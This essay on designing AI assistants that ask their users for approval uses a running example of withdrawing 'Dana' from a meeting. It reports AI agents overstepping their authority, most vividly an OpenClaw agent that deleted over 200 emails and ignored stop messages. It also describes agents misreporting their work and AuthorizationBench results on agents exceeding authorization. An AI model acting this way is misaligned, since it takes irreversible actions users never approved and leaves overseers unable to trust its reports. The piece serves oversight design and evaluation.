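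According to Scerri and colleagues, the new agents never repeated any of the four failures. The agents' mistakes were mostly minor, such as asking the user a few minutes too early. This is good evidence that planning ahead prevented the worst outcomes, though the group was small and included the people who built the system. The counts measure how often Friday acted alone, but not how often its user would have agreed. The researchers acknowledge that users' feedback was too subjective to establish whether the decisions were the best possible.

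A simple time limit can still work where the situation hardly varies. The auctions followed much the same pattern each time, so the researchers replaced the whole decision process for closing them with three lines of code and got nearly the same closing times.

### When Friday asked less

The researchers then varied the penalty for rearranging a meeting and counted the situations in which Friday would ask its user. Friday asked most often when the penalty was moderate. When the penalty was low, a mistaken postponement did little harm, so Friday postponed without asking. When it was very high, Friday could confidently rule out postponing, so again it did not ask.

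The same pattern appeared when they varied the value of the other attendees' time, but for a slightly different reason. When that time was very valuable, Friday couldn't risk waiting for a reply that might not come, so it decided alone even though its decisions were worse than the user's.

As the penalty for rearranging meetings rose, Friday also became more likely to announce that its user wasn't coming. A designer who heavily penalises postponements to spare colleagues inconvenience may therefore get an assistant that withdraws people from meetings instead.

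Hard limits protect against this better than adjusting the penalties. Friday's users could forbid or require particular actions, whatever the calculation recommended. Some banned it from moving meetings to lunchtime, and others from acting alone in certain situations. Ten such rules, pooled from all the users, removed 1,180 of the 2,760 situations in one version of the model, which still left Friday many decisions in the other 1,580.

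A rule that Friday must always ask could again leave everyone waiting for someone who isn't answering. When Dana sets a rule like that, Friday should also find out what she wants it to do if she can't be reached.

### Dana has not answered

At 2 pm on Thursday, the wish forecast for withdrawing Dana's acceptance is still 0.635. On the utilities used earlier, withdrawing is worth 0.635 and leaving her acceptance in place is worth 0.619. The assistant has a third option, which is to send the organiser a holding message asking to take Dana's item last. Suppose this costs 0.05 and gives a 60% chance that she will answer in time. Her answer would be worth 0.88, and if none comes the assistant withdraws:

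0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 0.635 − 0.05 ≈ 0.73

Sending the holding message is clearly better than acting at once or doing nothing if she had no chance of answering without it. If she might have answered anyway, the message is worth sending only if it raises that chance by at least about 20 percentage points. So if she was already more than 40% likely to answer in time, the assistant should send nothing and wait.

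Almost all of the benefit comes from the chance that Dana will answer. If she doesn't, the plan is worth 0.726 if the assistant leaves her acceptance in place and 0.732 if it withdraws her. That difference is too small to justify acting without authority, so the assistant should leave her acceptance in place unless she has given it standing permission to withdraw her from meetings.

The assistant also speaks for her when it sends a holding message, so she should approve that kind of message in advance. She may agree to this much more readily than to withdrawals. When she sets up the assistant, she could allow it to ask others to wait up to 15 minutes, once per meeting, if she hasn't answered.

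The penalty for sending the message matters here, as it did for Friday. If it were 0.15, the plan would be worth about 0.632, and an assistant that relied only on the calculation would withdraw her immediately.

### What silence means

Before an assistant asks its principal anything, it needs a rule for what to do if no answer comes. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) sets out ten levels of automation, from a person doing everything to a computer that ignores the person. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the person approves, so it does not act if they say nothing. At level 6, it gives the person a limited time to veto the action and goes ahead if they say nothing. At level 7, it acts and then always tells the person.

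Shneiderman criticises this scale in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) because it assumes that more automation must mean less human control. He wants designers to aim for high levels of both. Veto periods show why one scale isn't enough. A day's notice and a minute's notice are both level 6, but Dana has a lot of control if she gets a day and reads the notice, and none if she gets a minute while she is on a call.

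If the assistant treats silence as refusal, it never acts without Dana's approval, but doing nothing can also cause harm, as it did when the first Fridays left people sitting in meeting rooms. The assistant has no good grounds for treating silence after an ordinary question as consent, because Dana would have to reply whether her answer was yes or no.

Silence is better evidence of agreement after a notice such as "I'll withdraw you at two unless you object." Suppose Dana reads 70% of these notices in time and always objects if she disagrees. In 1,000 cases where the forecast probability that she wants to withdraw is 0.635, she would want to withdraw in 635 and stay silent in all of them. She would also stay silent in about 110 of the other 365 because she missed the notice. She would therefore want to withdraw in 635 of about 745 silent cases, so her silence raises the forecast to about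 0.85. If she reads only 20% of the notices, it rises only to about 0.69.

The veto period should depend on how quickly she usually responds. If a response is equally likely in every minute, the assistant must wait 2.3 times her average response time to catch 90% of her objections. Using the Elves' averages, that is about 12 minutes for someone at a desk, 2 hours 20 minutes for someone with a handheld, and four and a half days for a decision about a presentation.

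Some coding agents have used much shorter limits. In *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again*, a user describes looking back at the screen to find that Claude Code had answered its own question and carried on. It had begun to do this whenever a question went unanswered for 60 seconds. If people took as long to answer as the Elves' users did at their desks, fewer than one reply in five would arrive within that time. Users of another coding tool made a similar complaint on the Cursor forum, and one asked for an option to make it wait indefinitely.

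The time limit had a sensible purpose. Without it, an agent with an unanswered question stops work until the user comes back, as Tsukuboshi (2026) explains in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)*. The developer who built the question feature agreed on Hacker News that the limit should have been off by default, as it now is. The developer hadn't meant the questions to be a safety check, but some users had come to rely on them as one.

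The dispute suggests separating questions about details from requests for permission. If Dana doesn't say which font she wants, the assistant can pick one after a minute and tell her. If it asks whether it can withdraw her from a meeting, it shouldn't treat a minute's silence as a yes. When nobody else is waiting, the assistant often doesn't need a time limit. Anthropic's guide for developers describes how a program can put off a decision, shut down, and resume from the same point when the person answers.

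For actions that affect other people, Dana should agree to a veto period before the assistant uses one, so that she knows what her silence will mean. Even with her agreement, the action should be better than doing nothing if she never reads the notice. Withdrawing her acceptance just passes that test at a forecast of 0.635 but fails badly at 0.3, because the withdrawal would then be worth 0.3, compared with 0.82 for leaving her acceptance in place.

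### Working while the question is open

The Elves' model treats each decision separately, but several unanswered questions can need the same person's attention at once. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person who is only sometimes available. After asking a question, an agent can carry on with other work or search for the answer itself. If it finds the answer before the person replies, it withdraws the question.

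In this model, an agent with plenty of other work can do better by asking sooner, since the person may reply while the agent is busy. Dana's assistant should therefore ask about the review first and then gather last quarter's figures.

The assistant can also use the model to decide when to stop searching. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Dana's mail explains why she might skip the review, and that each search has a 50% chance of finding the explanation if it is there. The first search then has a 25% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 17% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 10% chance, because each failure makes it less likely that the mail contains an explanation.

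No method that ranks each question on its own can always choose the best one for the person to answer next. Wang and colleagues' method estimates how much any two tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, it reduced costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three common rules for when to ask.

They assume that a successful search gives the correct answer. That is reasonable for a delivery date recorded in an old order, but less so for Dana's wishes. If the assistant finds an email in which she tells the organiser she can't come, it can withdraw its question. If it finds her complaining to a friend about reviews, it has better evidence for its forecast, but it still doesn't have a decision from her.

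### What the colleagues are owed

Friday weighed everyone's time to try to do what was best for the whole group. Dana's assistant works for her, and her colleagues may never have agreed to let it manage their afternoon. But she has an obligation to them because she told them she would come and they planned around it.

If Dana isn't coming, an earlier warning is more useful to the others. On Wednesday the organiser could still move the review, but by 2.55 on Thursday the others can only start without her. The assistant should therefore decide when to ask her by working backwards from the latest time her answer would still be useful. If the organiser needs to know by noon and Dana takes an hour on average to answer her phone, the assistant should ask by about 9.40 to have a 90% chance of a reply in time.

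Warning Dana's colleagues reduces the harm to them but doesn't release her from her promise. The warning is also Dana's to give, so the assistant should press her for a decision rather than send them its forecast. But if the meeting has begun and she hasn't appeared by 3.05, the assistant can tell the organiser that it hasn't reached her and that they needn't wait, because they can already see that she isn't there and she can still join late. It would be sensible to get her general approval for such messages too.

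Current calendar software handles some of these problems cautiously. Microsoft's Copilot can reschedule meetings automatically, but it stops after moving one five times, on the grounds that the meeting probably isn't a priority. It also stops if the other person declines a one-to-one meeting, because it's unclear whether they want to cancel or find another time. An earlier version of Microsoft's help page *Automatically reschedule events* says that Copilot won't manage a meeting with more than one other attendee, which would rule out Dana's review.

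Someone who accepts invitations out of politeness may do better not to promise to attend. Microsoft's *Calendar Instructions in Outlook and Copilot* describes rules that can automatically accept, decline or "follow" meetings. Following a meeting keeps the user informed while leaving their time free. If Dana had followed the review, her colleagues would have had no reason to delay the start for her.

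### What the assistant's actions reveal

Even a carefully worded holding message can reveal a forecast. Suppose Dana's colleagues think she misses 30% of her meetings, and her assistant sends holding messages before 90% of the meetings she misses and 10% of those she attends. Once they notice the pattern, they can infer from a message that there is about a 79% chance she won't come. Augur displayed its attendance forecasts, but here her colleagues could work out a similar forecast from the assistant's behaviour.

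The Elves revealed a lot about their users. The agents posted people's locations on a web page, which saved colleagues from having to look for them but made users feel they had less privacy. Anyone using the group's auction viewer could also see the agents' bids to give presentations. In one published example, an agent bid that its user was capable of presenting but unwilling. The user might have preferred to give colleagues a more tactful reason or no reason at all.

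Some users began arriving for meetings a minute or two early so that Friday wouldn't decide they were late and postpone the meeting. This may have made them more punctual, but they were now managing their assistant's effect on other people.

*Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008) later drew lessons from the project about privacy, social norms and when agents should act alone. The AI Incident Database lists *Electric Elves* under the heading "Machine Personal Assistants Failed to Maintain Social Norms".

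Hiding the assistant's part in a message can also mislead people about the principal. Microsoft says attendees currently can't tell when Copilot has rescheduled a meeting. If it moves Dana's meeting with a colleague five times, the colleague will probably think Dana did it and draw conclusions about how much she values the meeting. The assistant could avoid this by saying that it sent the message, as long as it didn't also explain what it expects Dana to do.

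An assistant can reveal less by following a fixed routine. If it sent the organiser a short confirmation request before every meeting, the request would not reveal whether it expected Dana to attend, but her colleagues would get many more messages. It could instead send a message only when a particular event occurs, such as her 2 pm call running past 2.55, and mention only that event. Her colleagues would learn that she was on a call, so she should decide beforehand whether they may know that.

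## Designing the request for confirmation

If Dana accepts forty invitations a month and her assistant asks about every one it doubts, she will soon tap "yes" without reading. The calculations so far have mostly treated her answer as a considered decision. Whether she considers it depends on when and how often the assistant asks, and on what the question tells her.

### Placing checks in a longer task

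Withdrawing from a meeting is a single action, but many of an assistant's tasks have steps that depend on earlier ones. Suppose Dana asks the assistant to move the review to another day. It has to find a time that suits five people, book a room, attach the right figures and write the new invitation. If it picks the wrong week, the later steps will be wrong too.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people supervise AI agents on tasks such as booking a trip or turning invoices into a spreadsheet. In four of the five tasks, people checked the work only at the end, and seven of the eight disliked this. They nearly always dealt with mistakes in the same order:

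1. Confirm: look at the final result and decide whether it is right.
2. Diagnose: if it isn't, go through the steps from the beginning to find the first mistake.
3. Correct: tell the agent how to fix that step.
4. Redo: wait while the agent repeats that step and everything after it.

Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a model that places checks so as to minimise the user's expected time. If the user has confirmed everything up to step *i* and the next check comes after step *j*, the expected time to finish is:

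T(i, j) = C + P × V(j) + sum over m from i + 1 to j of Q(m) × [D(m) + F + R(m, j) + V(m − 1)]

*C* is the time it takes to confirm. *P* is the probability that every step since the last check is right, in which case the lowest expected time to finish from step *j* is *V(j)*. *Q(m)* is the probability that the first mistake is at step *m*. The user then spends *D(m)* inspecting the steps up to *m* and *F* explaining the fix, and the agent spends *R(m, j)* redoing steps *m* to *j*. The last term is the expected time to finish from step *m* − 1, the last one known to be right. The program works backwards from the end of the task, keeping the best next check for each starting point.

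For Dana's four steps, suppose she needs 10 seconds to confirm and 5 to inspect a step, and the assistant needs 20 to redo one. Leaving out the first run and the time she spends explaining fixes, the formula gives:

| When Dana checks | Each step 80% reliable | Each step 99% reliable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After every step | 75 seconds | 41 seconds |
| After steps 2 and 4 | 67 seconds | 22 seconds |
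| Only at the end | 80 seconds | 13 seconds |

If the assistant predicts intentions correctly 80% of the time, a check halfway through is worthwhile because it stops the assistant from building on a mistake. At 99%, mistakes are so rare that the check mostly wastes time.

Zhou and colleagues tested their schedules with 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped online, edited images and played the cooking game Overcooked. Each person did each kind of task twice, once with checks where the model placed them and once with a single check at the end. The intermediate checks cut the average time by 13.54%, from 265 seconds to 229, and 39 people (81%) preferred them. The checks reduced the time by about 29% when the agent's mistake came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the mistake came late.

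The real saving is probably smaller, because the timed comparison seems to cover only runs that contained a mistake. An extra check can only add time to a run without one, and even at the error rates the researchers assumed, about a third of the tasks would have had no mistake.

Those error rates also come from older agents. Zhou and colleagues assumed that each step was 87.5% to 93% reliable, based on their trial runs and in line with benchmarks on which agents completed about 30% of multi-step tasks. They mention models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, and newer ones make fewer mistakes. In their simulation of a 16-step task, the best schedule has a check after nearly every step when steps are 70% reliable or less, but only one check, at the end, when they are 99% reliable. A designer should therefore measure how reliable each step is now and recalculate the schedule rather than copy the study's.

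For Dana, a bigger limitation is that the model counts only time and assumes the agent can redo whatever went wrong. Her assistant can rebook a room, but it can't undo a cancellation notice that four colleagues have already read. However reliable it is, the assistant should ask for confirmation before it sends a message to other people. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future work study mandatory checks of this kind for high-stakes actions.

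The model also assumes that a user who checks will notice a mistake. In the eight-person study, people missed a mistake in 5 of 40 trials, even though their job was to look for mistakes.

### When approval becomes a habit

The best evidence about how people answer frequent requests comes from Claude Code, which used to ask by default before every file change and shell command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%.

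Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers were asked, partway through a coding session, to approve one clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than Dana does. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing most of these requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But even if real users were three times as careful as the testers, they would still approve more than half of the dangerous commands.

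Habitual approval makes a question much less valuable. On the utilities used earlier, asking Dana about withdrawing was worth 0.88 at a forecast of 0.635, provided she answered correctly. If she approves a share *r* of the withdrawals she doesn't want, the value is:

value of asking = 0.88 − 0.365 × r

When *r* reaches about 0.68, asking is worth no more than withdrawing without asking. At the testers' rate of 0.864, asking is worth 0.57, less than doing nothing (0.62). Asking also leaves a record that Dana consented to something she never really considered.

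Each question can also worsen her answers to later ones. If the assistant has asked her fifty times about fonts and rooms, she may pay little attention when it asks about withdrawing from the review.

People do seem to read some requests. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time. Plans may be wrong more often than single commands, so attention alone doesn't explain the higher rejection rate. But Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* also says that users tend to want to exercise judgement over the overall strategy, and a plan lets them do that. Dana's assistant could show her a plan on Monday that lists the three meetings it has doubts about that week, instead of interrupting her three times.

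Users also supervise an agent differently as they gain experience with it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new users of Claude Code let it run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of steps compared with about 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users no longer approving each step and instead stepping in when something goes wrong.

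That works for a programmer who is watching the screen and can undo a change. Dana will often be on a call when her assistant acts, so she can't step in. If she moves to this style of supervision, it should cover only actions she can still reverse when she next checks.

### Pausing at real choices

An assistant can ask fewer questions without hiding decisions from its user if it asks only when the user has a real choice to make. Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) built Morae, a web agent for blind and low-vision people that tries to do this.

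In the first stage of the study, four people used an ordinary agent for a week. One participant asked for the cheapest sparkling water. Several flavours had the same lowest price, and the agent picked one without mentioning the others. The agent reported completing 484 tasks but had done only 189 correctly. In 182 of the others, the user had left something unspecified or more than one option fitted the request. Interviews about a sample of such tasks showed that in 95% of cases the participants had never realised they had a choice. People can't correct a decision they don't know about, so a lack of complaints is poor evidence that an agent is choosing well.

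At each step, Morae checks whether several options fit the request and whether the user has left out something important. Its next move depends on the answers:

- If it hasn't yet done what is needed to see the options, such as sorting the products by price, it does that first.
- If there is a real choice and it has enough detail to describe the options, it pauses and asks.
- If there is a real choice but it lacks the detail, it gathers more information.
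- If there is no real choice, it carries on.

The order matters because an early question is often useless. If the assistant asks Dana "Which day would you like for the review?" before comparing the five calendars, she has to work out which times are free. If it compares them first, it may find that only Friday at 11 and Monday at 2 are free, and that Friday at 11 falls in her writing time. It can then ask her to choose between those two slots.

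Peng and colleagues tested Morae's pausing on 256 tasks, half of which required asking the user a question. Morae paused at the right step in about 66% of the tasks that required one, compared with 51% for OpenAI's Operator agent and only 18% for an agent that was simply told to pause when preferences were unclear. Checking at every step evidently works much better than a general instruction to "ask if unsure."

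About 40% of Morae's pauses were still unnecessary or came too early. It succeeded on 45% of the tasks that needed no question, compared with 56% for Operator, so some of its gains came with more failures on simple tasks. Morae used GPT-4o, and a newer model would probably improve both results. In a further study, ten blind and low-vision participants completed more tasks with Morae than with the other agents and chose options that suited them better.

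An assistant can take some helpful actions without asking. *Like an Intuitive and Courteous Butler* (Yorke-Smith, Saadati and colleagues, 2009) describes a proactive assistant for managing tasks, designed as part of CALO, the SRI project that also produced PTIME. A separate layer added to the agent identifies actions that might help and determines when it is appropriate to perform them. It is useful to judge helpfulness and appropriateness separately because an action can be very helpful but inappropriate for the assistant to take.

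Claude Code now makes a similar separation. It can read files without a check. It can also edit files in the current project, because the user can review and undo those changes. Most other actions go to an automated reviewer. Dana's assistant could likewise read her connected calendar and create private holds and unsent drafts that she can delete. Anything that reaches another person would need her approval or a standing permission.

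### What the request should contain

A poor request to Dana might read:

> Your Thursday looks busy! Shall I tidy up your afternoon?
>
> Yes, please / Remind me later

She can't tell from this that "yes" means withdrawing from the review, and there is no way to say no. A better request would be:

> Withdraw from Thursday's 3 pm review? You accepted three weeks ago, and four people expect you. You have missed eight of the last ten meetings like this, though perhaps not by choice. If you withdraw, the organiser will immediately get this message: "Sorry, I can't make Thursday's review. Please go ahead without me." They may drop your item from the agenda. You can choose "Keep my place", "Keep my place and remind me at 2.45 pm" or "Withdraw me". If you don't answer, you will stay on the list.

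This request states the action in the first line and includes the exact message. A summary wouldn't be enough, because agents don't always do what they describe. In the eight-person study by Zhou and colleagues, the most common error was a mismatch between what the agent reported doing and what it did. In one case, the agent reported in its list of actions that it had chosen 4 July as the start of a hotel stay, but the screenshot showed 9 July.

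The assistant shows the evidence for its forecast as a count, which Dana can compare with her own memory. A bare "64% likely" would give her nothing to check. But if the forecast rests partly on a private message to a friend, the assistant shouldn't include that message in a notification on a phone that other people can see.

Dana may have forgotten that she accepted, or may not have thought about what her colleagues will do if she withdraws, so the request mentions the commitment and the likely effect on them before she chooses. It also offers a warning at 2.45, because a plain yes or no would leave out the option she probably wants if her calls overrun. She can refuse with one tap and doesn't have to give a reason.

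Letting the assistant's own model write the whole request is risky because the model can make a weak case sound strong. Anthropic had this concern about its automated reviewer, so it shows the reviewer the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but removes the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. Dana does need some explanation, which a designer can provide with a fixed template that takes the date, the number of attendees and the attendance count directly from the calendar.

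A request this long suits a broken promise to four people. For a choice between two free rooms, one line is enough.

### Standing permissions

If Dana keeps approving the same kind of withdrawal, the assistant could offer to stop asking, but it shouldn't assume that her earlier approvals already give it permission. Anthropic found this mistake when it tested its automated reviewer on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone too far, 17% of which the reviewer let through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly counted something as the user's consent, for instance an earlier approval of a similar action.

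A simple estimate shows how little one approval tells the assistant. Suppose it starts with no idea how often Dana would want to withdraw from a certain kind of meeting. A standard estimate is then:

(number of yeses + 1) / (number of answers + 2)

One yes gives a forecast of 2/3, or 0.67. She would have to say yes eight times in a row to reach 0.90, just above the act threshold calculated earlier. Both figures hold only if she means every yes. If she approves every withdrawal she wants and 86% of those she doesn't want, her yes raises the forecast for that withdrawal from 0.5 to only 0.54, and it is even weaker evidence about the next meeting.

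Even eight sincere answers are only a reason to offer her a standing permission. The offer should set out what the permission covers:

> For the next eight weeks, withdraw me from internal meetings of five or more people if I have a client call at the same time. Send the organiser my usual apology and tell me straight away. Do this no more than twice a week, and never for a meeting I have told you to keep.

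The rule depends on a clash in her calendar, which she can check, rather than on the assistant's estimate of her mood. The weekly limit stops a faulty rule from emptying her calendar before she notices. If she changes jobs and forgets the rule, it lapses on its expiry date, so nobody has to guess whether she still wants it.

People often grant far more permission than they need. Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting it run certain shell commands without asking. Most of those rules in effect allowed any command, because they let Claude Code run any program written in a language such as Python. When a user switches to auto mode, Claude Code sets aside these broad rules and keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter. Matt Robb's "always allow" setting on Marketplace was also broad, covering both accepting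 an offer and giving out his address.

A designer can help users see how broad a permission is by showing them past cases it would have covered. Before Dana agrees to a rule, the assistant could list the meetings from the past two months that the rule would have covered. If she sees her annual appraisal on the list, she will narrow the rule.

It would be better to offer an "always allow" button in a weekly summary, when nothing is waiting on the answer, than beside an ordinary "yes" button. Users who are tired of being asked are the most tempted to press it there and the least likely to think about its scope.

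An assistant can also be given more or less permission depending on its record. Zhou and colleagues propose updating the estimated reliability of each step after each result, so that successes lead to fewer checks and failures to more. One of their participants compared the agent to a new employee, who has to show intermediate work until they have done the job correctly several times. This makes sense for checks on how well the assistant carries out a task Dana has given it. If it has booked fifty rooms without a mistake, she needn't inspect the fifty-first, but that record doesn't give it authority to decide which meetings she attends.

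If Dana reverses an action taken under a standing permission, the assistant should suspend that permission and ask her what went wrong. It should also start asking for confirmation again when the job becomes much bigger or changes in kind, because a good record on easy cases may not carry over.

### Keeping the rule outside the model's memory

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, lost control of an AI agent called OpenClaw. According to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions, wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), she had asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. When she connected it to her real one, it deleted more than 200 emails.

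Yue believes her instruction was lost during compaction, according to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, which draws on a TechCrunch report. A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long session fills the window, the agent's software compacts the earlier text, compressing it to make room. Yue's real inbox held far more than the test one, and Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent lost her instructions during compaction.

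Willison (2026) describes a screenshot of the agent preparing a "nuclear option", its term for binning every older email not on its list of emails to keep. Yue messaged it from her phone to stop, but it carried on. She had to run to her computer and shut down the processes there.

Her rule was clear, and the agent had apparently followed it for weeks. But the rule existed only as a sentence in the conversation, so nothing prevented a deletion once that sentence was gone. A better summary might have kept the rule, but a designer shouldn't rely on that for anything important.

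It is safer to put the rule in the software that connects the model to the mailbox. The model can propose a deletion or a withdrawal, but the software carries it out only if it finds a matching approval from the user. An unapproved action still fails if the model fails to retain the rule, misinterprets it or treats it as no longer applicable. In Claude's apps, for example, users can mark each type of action as always allowed, needing approval or blocked, according to Anthropic, so Claude can read a calendar freely but needs approval to send an invitation.

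The software should tie each approval to one exact action. If Dana approves an apology to the organiser of Thursday's review, her approval shouldn't cover a different message or next week's review. The approval should also lapse if the organiser moves the meeting before the message goes out. For a batch, she should see the full list, because approving one deletion is very different from approving 200.

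A stop command also needs a separate route. Yue's messages went to the same agent that was deleting her email, and she regained control only by bypassing it. Dana should have a button on her phone that cuts off the assistant's access to her accounts without relying on the model to process or follow a command.

### What current products ask about

Vendors differ in which actions they treat as needing a person's approval:

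| Product | Asks the user first | Goes ahead without asking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google's Gemini Spark | Sending messages and changing the user's data | Bulk changes to a private to-do list |
| Meta's Muse | "Sensitive actions", such as emails and purchases | Lower-risk tasks the user has already authorised |
| OpenAI's dots | Placing an order | Background research with read-only tools |
| Claude's apps, with individual permissions | Actions the user has marked as needing approval | Actions the user has marked as always allowed |
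| Claude Code in auto mode | Further actions, after the automated reviewer blocks three in a row or 20 in a session | Reading, editing within the project, and whatever the reviewer passes |

Coding agents have moved furthest away from asking for confirmation. Under Claude Code's old rule, every file change and shell command needed approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls that rule "purposefully conservative" but notes that it prevented people from starting a large task and walking away. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a similar alternative in OpenAI's Codex, called Auto-review, in which a separate agent gives the final approval in borderline cases.

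Some actions are off limits even with an automated reviewer. Anthropic designed Claude Code's reviewer never to approve sending a user's code or secrets to an outside destination. Someone who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Dana's assistant might have an equivalent rule never to forward the contents of her private messages to colleagues, whatever reason it gives.

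Automated review is spreading beyond programming. In late October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The reviewer would allow safe actions and block risky ones, and Claude would look for another route when an action was blocked.

This should help with actions that are dangerous whoever requests them, such as emptying an inbox. Dana's review is different because a polite apology to four colleagues looks harmless, and whether it is right depends on whether she wants to send it. An automated reviewer finds that as hard to work out as the assistant does, and Anthropic's tests suggest that its reviewer fails most often at judging consent.

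Most of the rules in the table also sort actions by type, such as sending, buying or deleting. Accepting an invitation and withdrawing an acceptance are both replies to an organiser, so a rule about replies treats them alike. A designer could require the assistant to ask before reversing anything the user has told another person, unless a standing permission covers that case. The calendar already records which invitations Dana has accepted, so the software can enforce this requirement without a forecast.

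## Testing for overreach and for over-asking

Software can block some unauthorised actions, but a designer still needs to know how often the assistant attempts them and how often it asks unnecessary questions. Both have to be measured in the same assistant, because it could avoid overstepping by asking about everything, or avoid unnecessary questions by never asking.

### Measuring overreach apart from harm

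An unauthorised action often does no damage. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user, Emily, who asks an agent which emails she could archive or delete. The agent sends her a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a few promotions. Unlike Summer Yue, Emily loses nothing that matters to her, so the agent would pass a test that counted only damage.

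AuthorizationBench, a set of tests published in October 2026, counts unauthorised actions directly. Each test consists of an instruction, the outcomes that would complete the task, and the actions that would go beyond it. In one, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent completes the task by reporting the right fix, but it oversteps by also using the user's account to post a reply that contains sensitive code.

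The researchers started with 44 documented cases from forums, news reports, policy documents and research papers. They turned each case into a task, then made 242 variations by changing the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent, for a total of 286 tasks. The agents worked with simulated services that didn't block the unauthorised action, but the agents could always complete the task without it. A language model played the principal and replied only when the agent contacted it.

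Zhang and colleagues tested four models at low and high reasoning effort in three harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools. Each of the 24 configurations attempted every task once, for 6,864 runs in total. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of all runs and in 19.1% of those where they completed the task, so completing a task was no sign of restraint. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best configuration, which used GPT-5.6 Sol, to 26.6% for the worst, which used GLM 5.3.

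Zhang and colleagues generalize too far when they conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authority in one of them. Every AuthorizationBench task derives from a case in which an agent did overstep, and each includes something that encourages overstepping. *SNARE* (2026) reports a very similar rate for coding agents, 19.51%, but its scenarios were also designed to bring out the fault. The rate on ordinary errands is probably lower. On the other hand, AuthorizationBench counts only the actions its designers listed in advance, so it would miss an agent that overstepped in some other way.

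The overall rate was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) and high effort (19.1%). But more reasoning lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 17.0% to 13.9% and raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 16.2% to 19.6%. Designers should therefore test at the reasoning effort that users will get.

In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under benign pressure (23.5% of runs) than under malicious pressure (17.6%). The malicious tasks contained planted commands or forged approvals, while the benign ones contained difficulties such as a vague instruction, an outdated instruction, or an authorised route that took more steps than a shortcut. Developers have put a lot of work into making agents resist planted commands, which may explain the difference. Dana's assistant is much more likely to meet a benign pressure, such as her complaint to a friend about reviews.

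Agents were about as likely to overstep when the action would do direct harm (17.9%) as when it wouldn't (20.8%). The difference is small enough to be due to chance. Tasks without direct harm accounted for 36.6% of all overreach, which a test covering only harmful actions would have missed.

### Whether asking prevents overreach

In 2,182 of the runs, the agent consulted the principal before completing the task. It overstepped in 14.0% of these, compared with 21.6% of the rest. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task.

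It would be natural to conclude that asking prevents overreach, but the agents chose when to ask. They may have asked mostly in tasks where the limits of their authority were easy to see, and they would have respected those limits anyway. Suppose asking had no effect at all, and 2,000 runs had turned out like this:

| Limits of authority | Agent asked | Agent didn't ask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to see | 40 of 500 overstepped (8%) | 40 of 500 overstepped (8%) |
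| Hard to see | 45 of 150 overstepped (30%) | 255 of 850 overstepped (30%) |
| All runs | 85 of 650 overstepped (13%) | 295 of 1,350 overstepped (22%) |

These invented totals are close to the real ones, yet asking makes no difference in either kind of task.

The timing of the questions is another reason for caution. Of the runs in which an agent overstepped, 313 contained a question to the principal. In 214 of these, every question came after the first unauthorised action, so none could have prevented that action.

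Correcting for this by counting those 214 runs as ones in which the agent didn't ask in time makes the comparison unfair. It gives an overreach rate of 4.9% in runs where the agent asked first and 25.2% in the others. But an agent that oversteps at its third step has had only two steps in which to ask, while an agent that never oversteps has the whole run. Asking would therefore look protective even if agents asked at random moments.

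The simulated principal was also unusually helpful. It always answered and had instructions to refuse every unauthorised proposal, whereas Dana may be on a call or may approve without reading. Zhang and colleagues want studies with real principals before anyone concludes from the association that asking helps.

Asking probably helps somewhat, since an agent that proposes a specific action and hears "no" will usually drop it. To measure how much, a designer could give one agent the same tasks many times and, in a random half of the runs, require it to ask before any action that affects other people.

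Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, come a little closer to that experiment by running the same models in different frameworks (the agent software around a model). They gave coding agents 500 harmless requests and recorded about 7,500 runs. In OpenHands, which asks before continuing, agents overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model. In Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, the range was 5.4% to 27.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone went from 1.1% in one framework to 27.7% in another.

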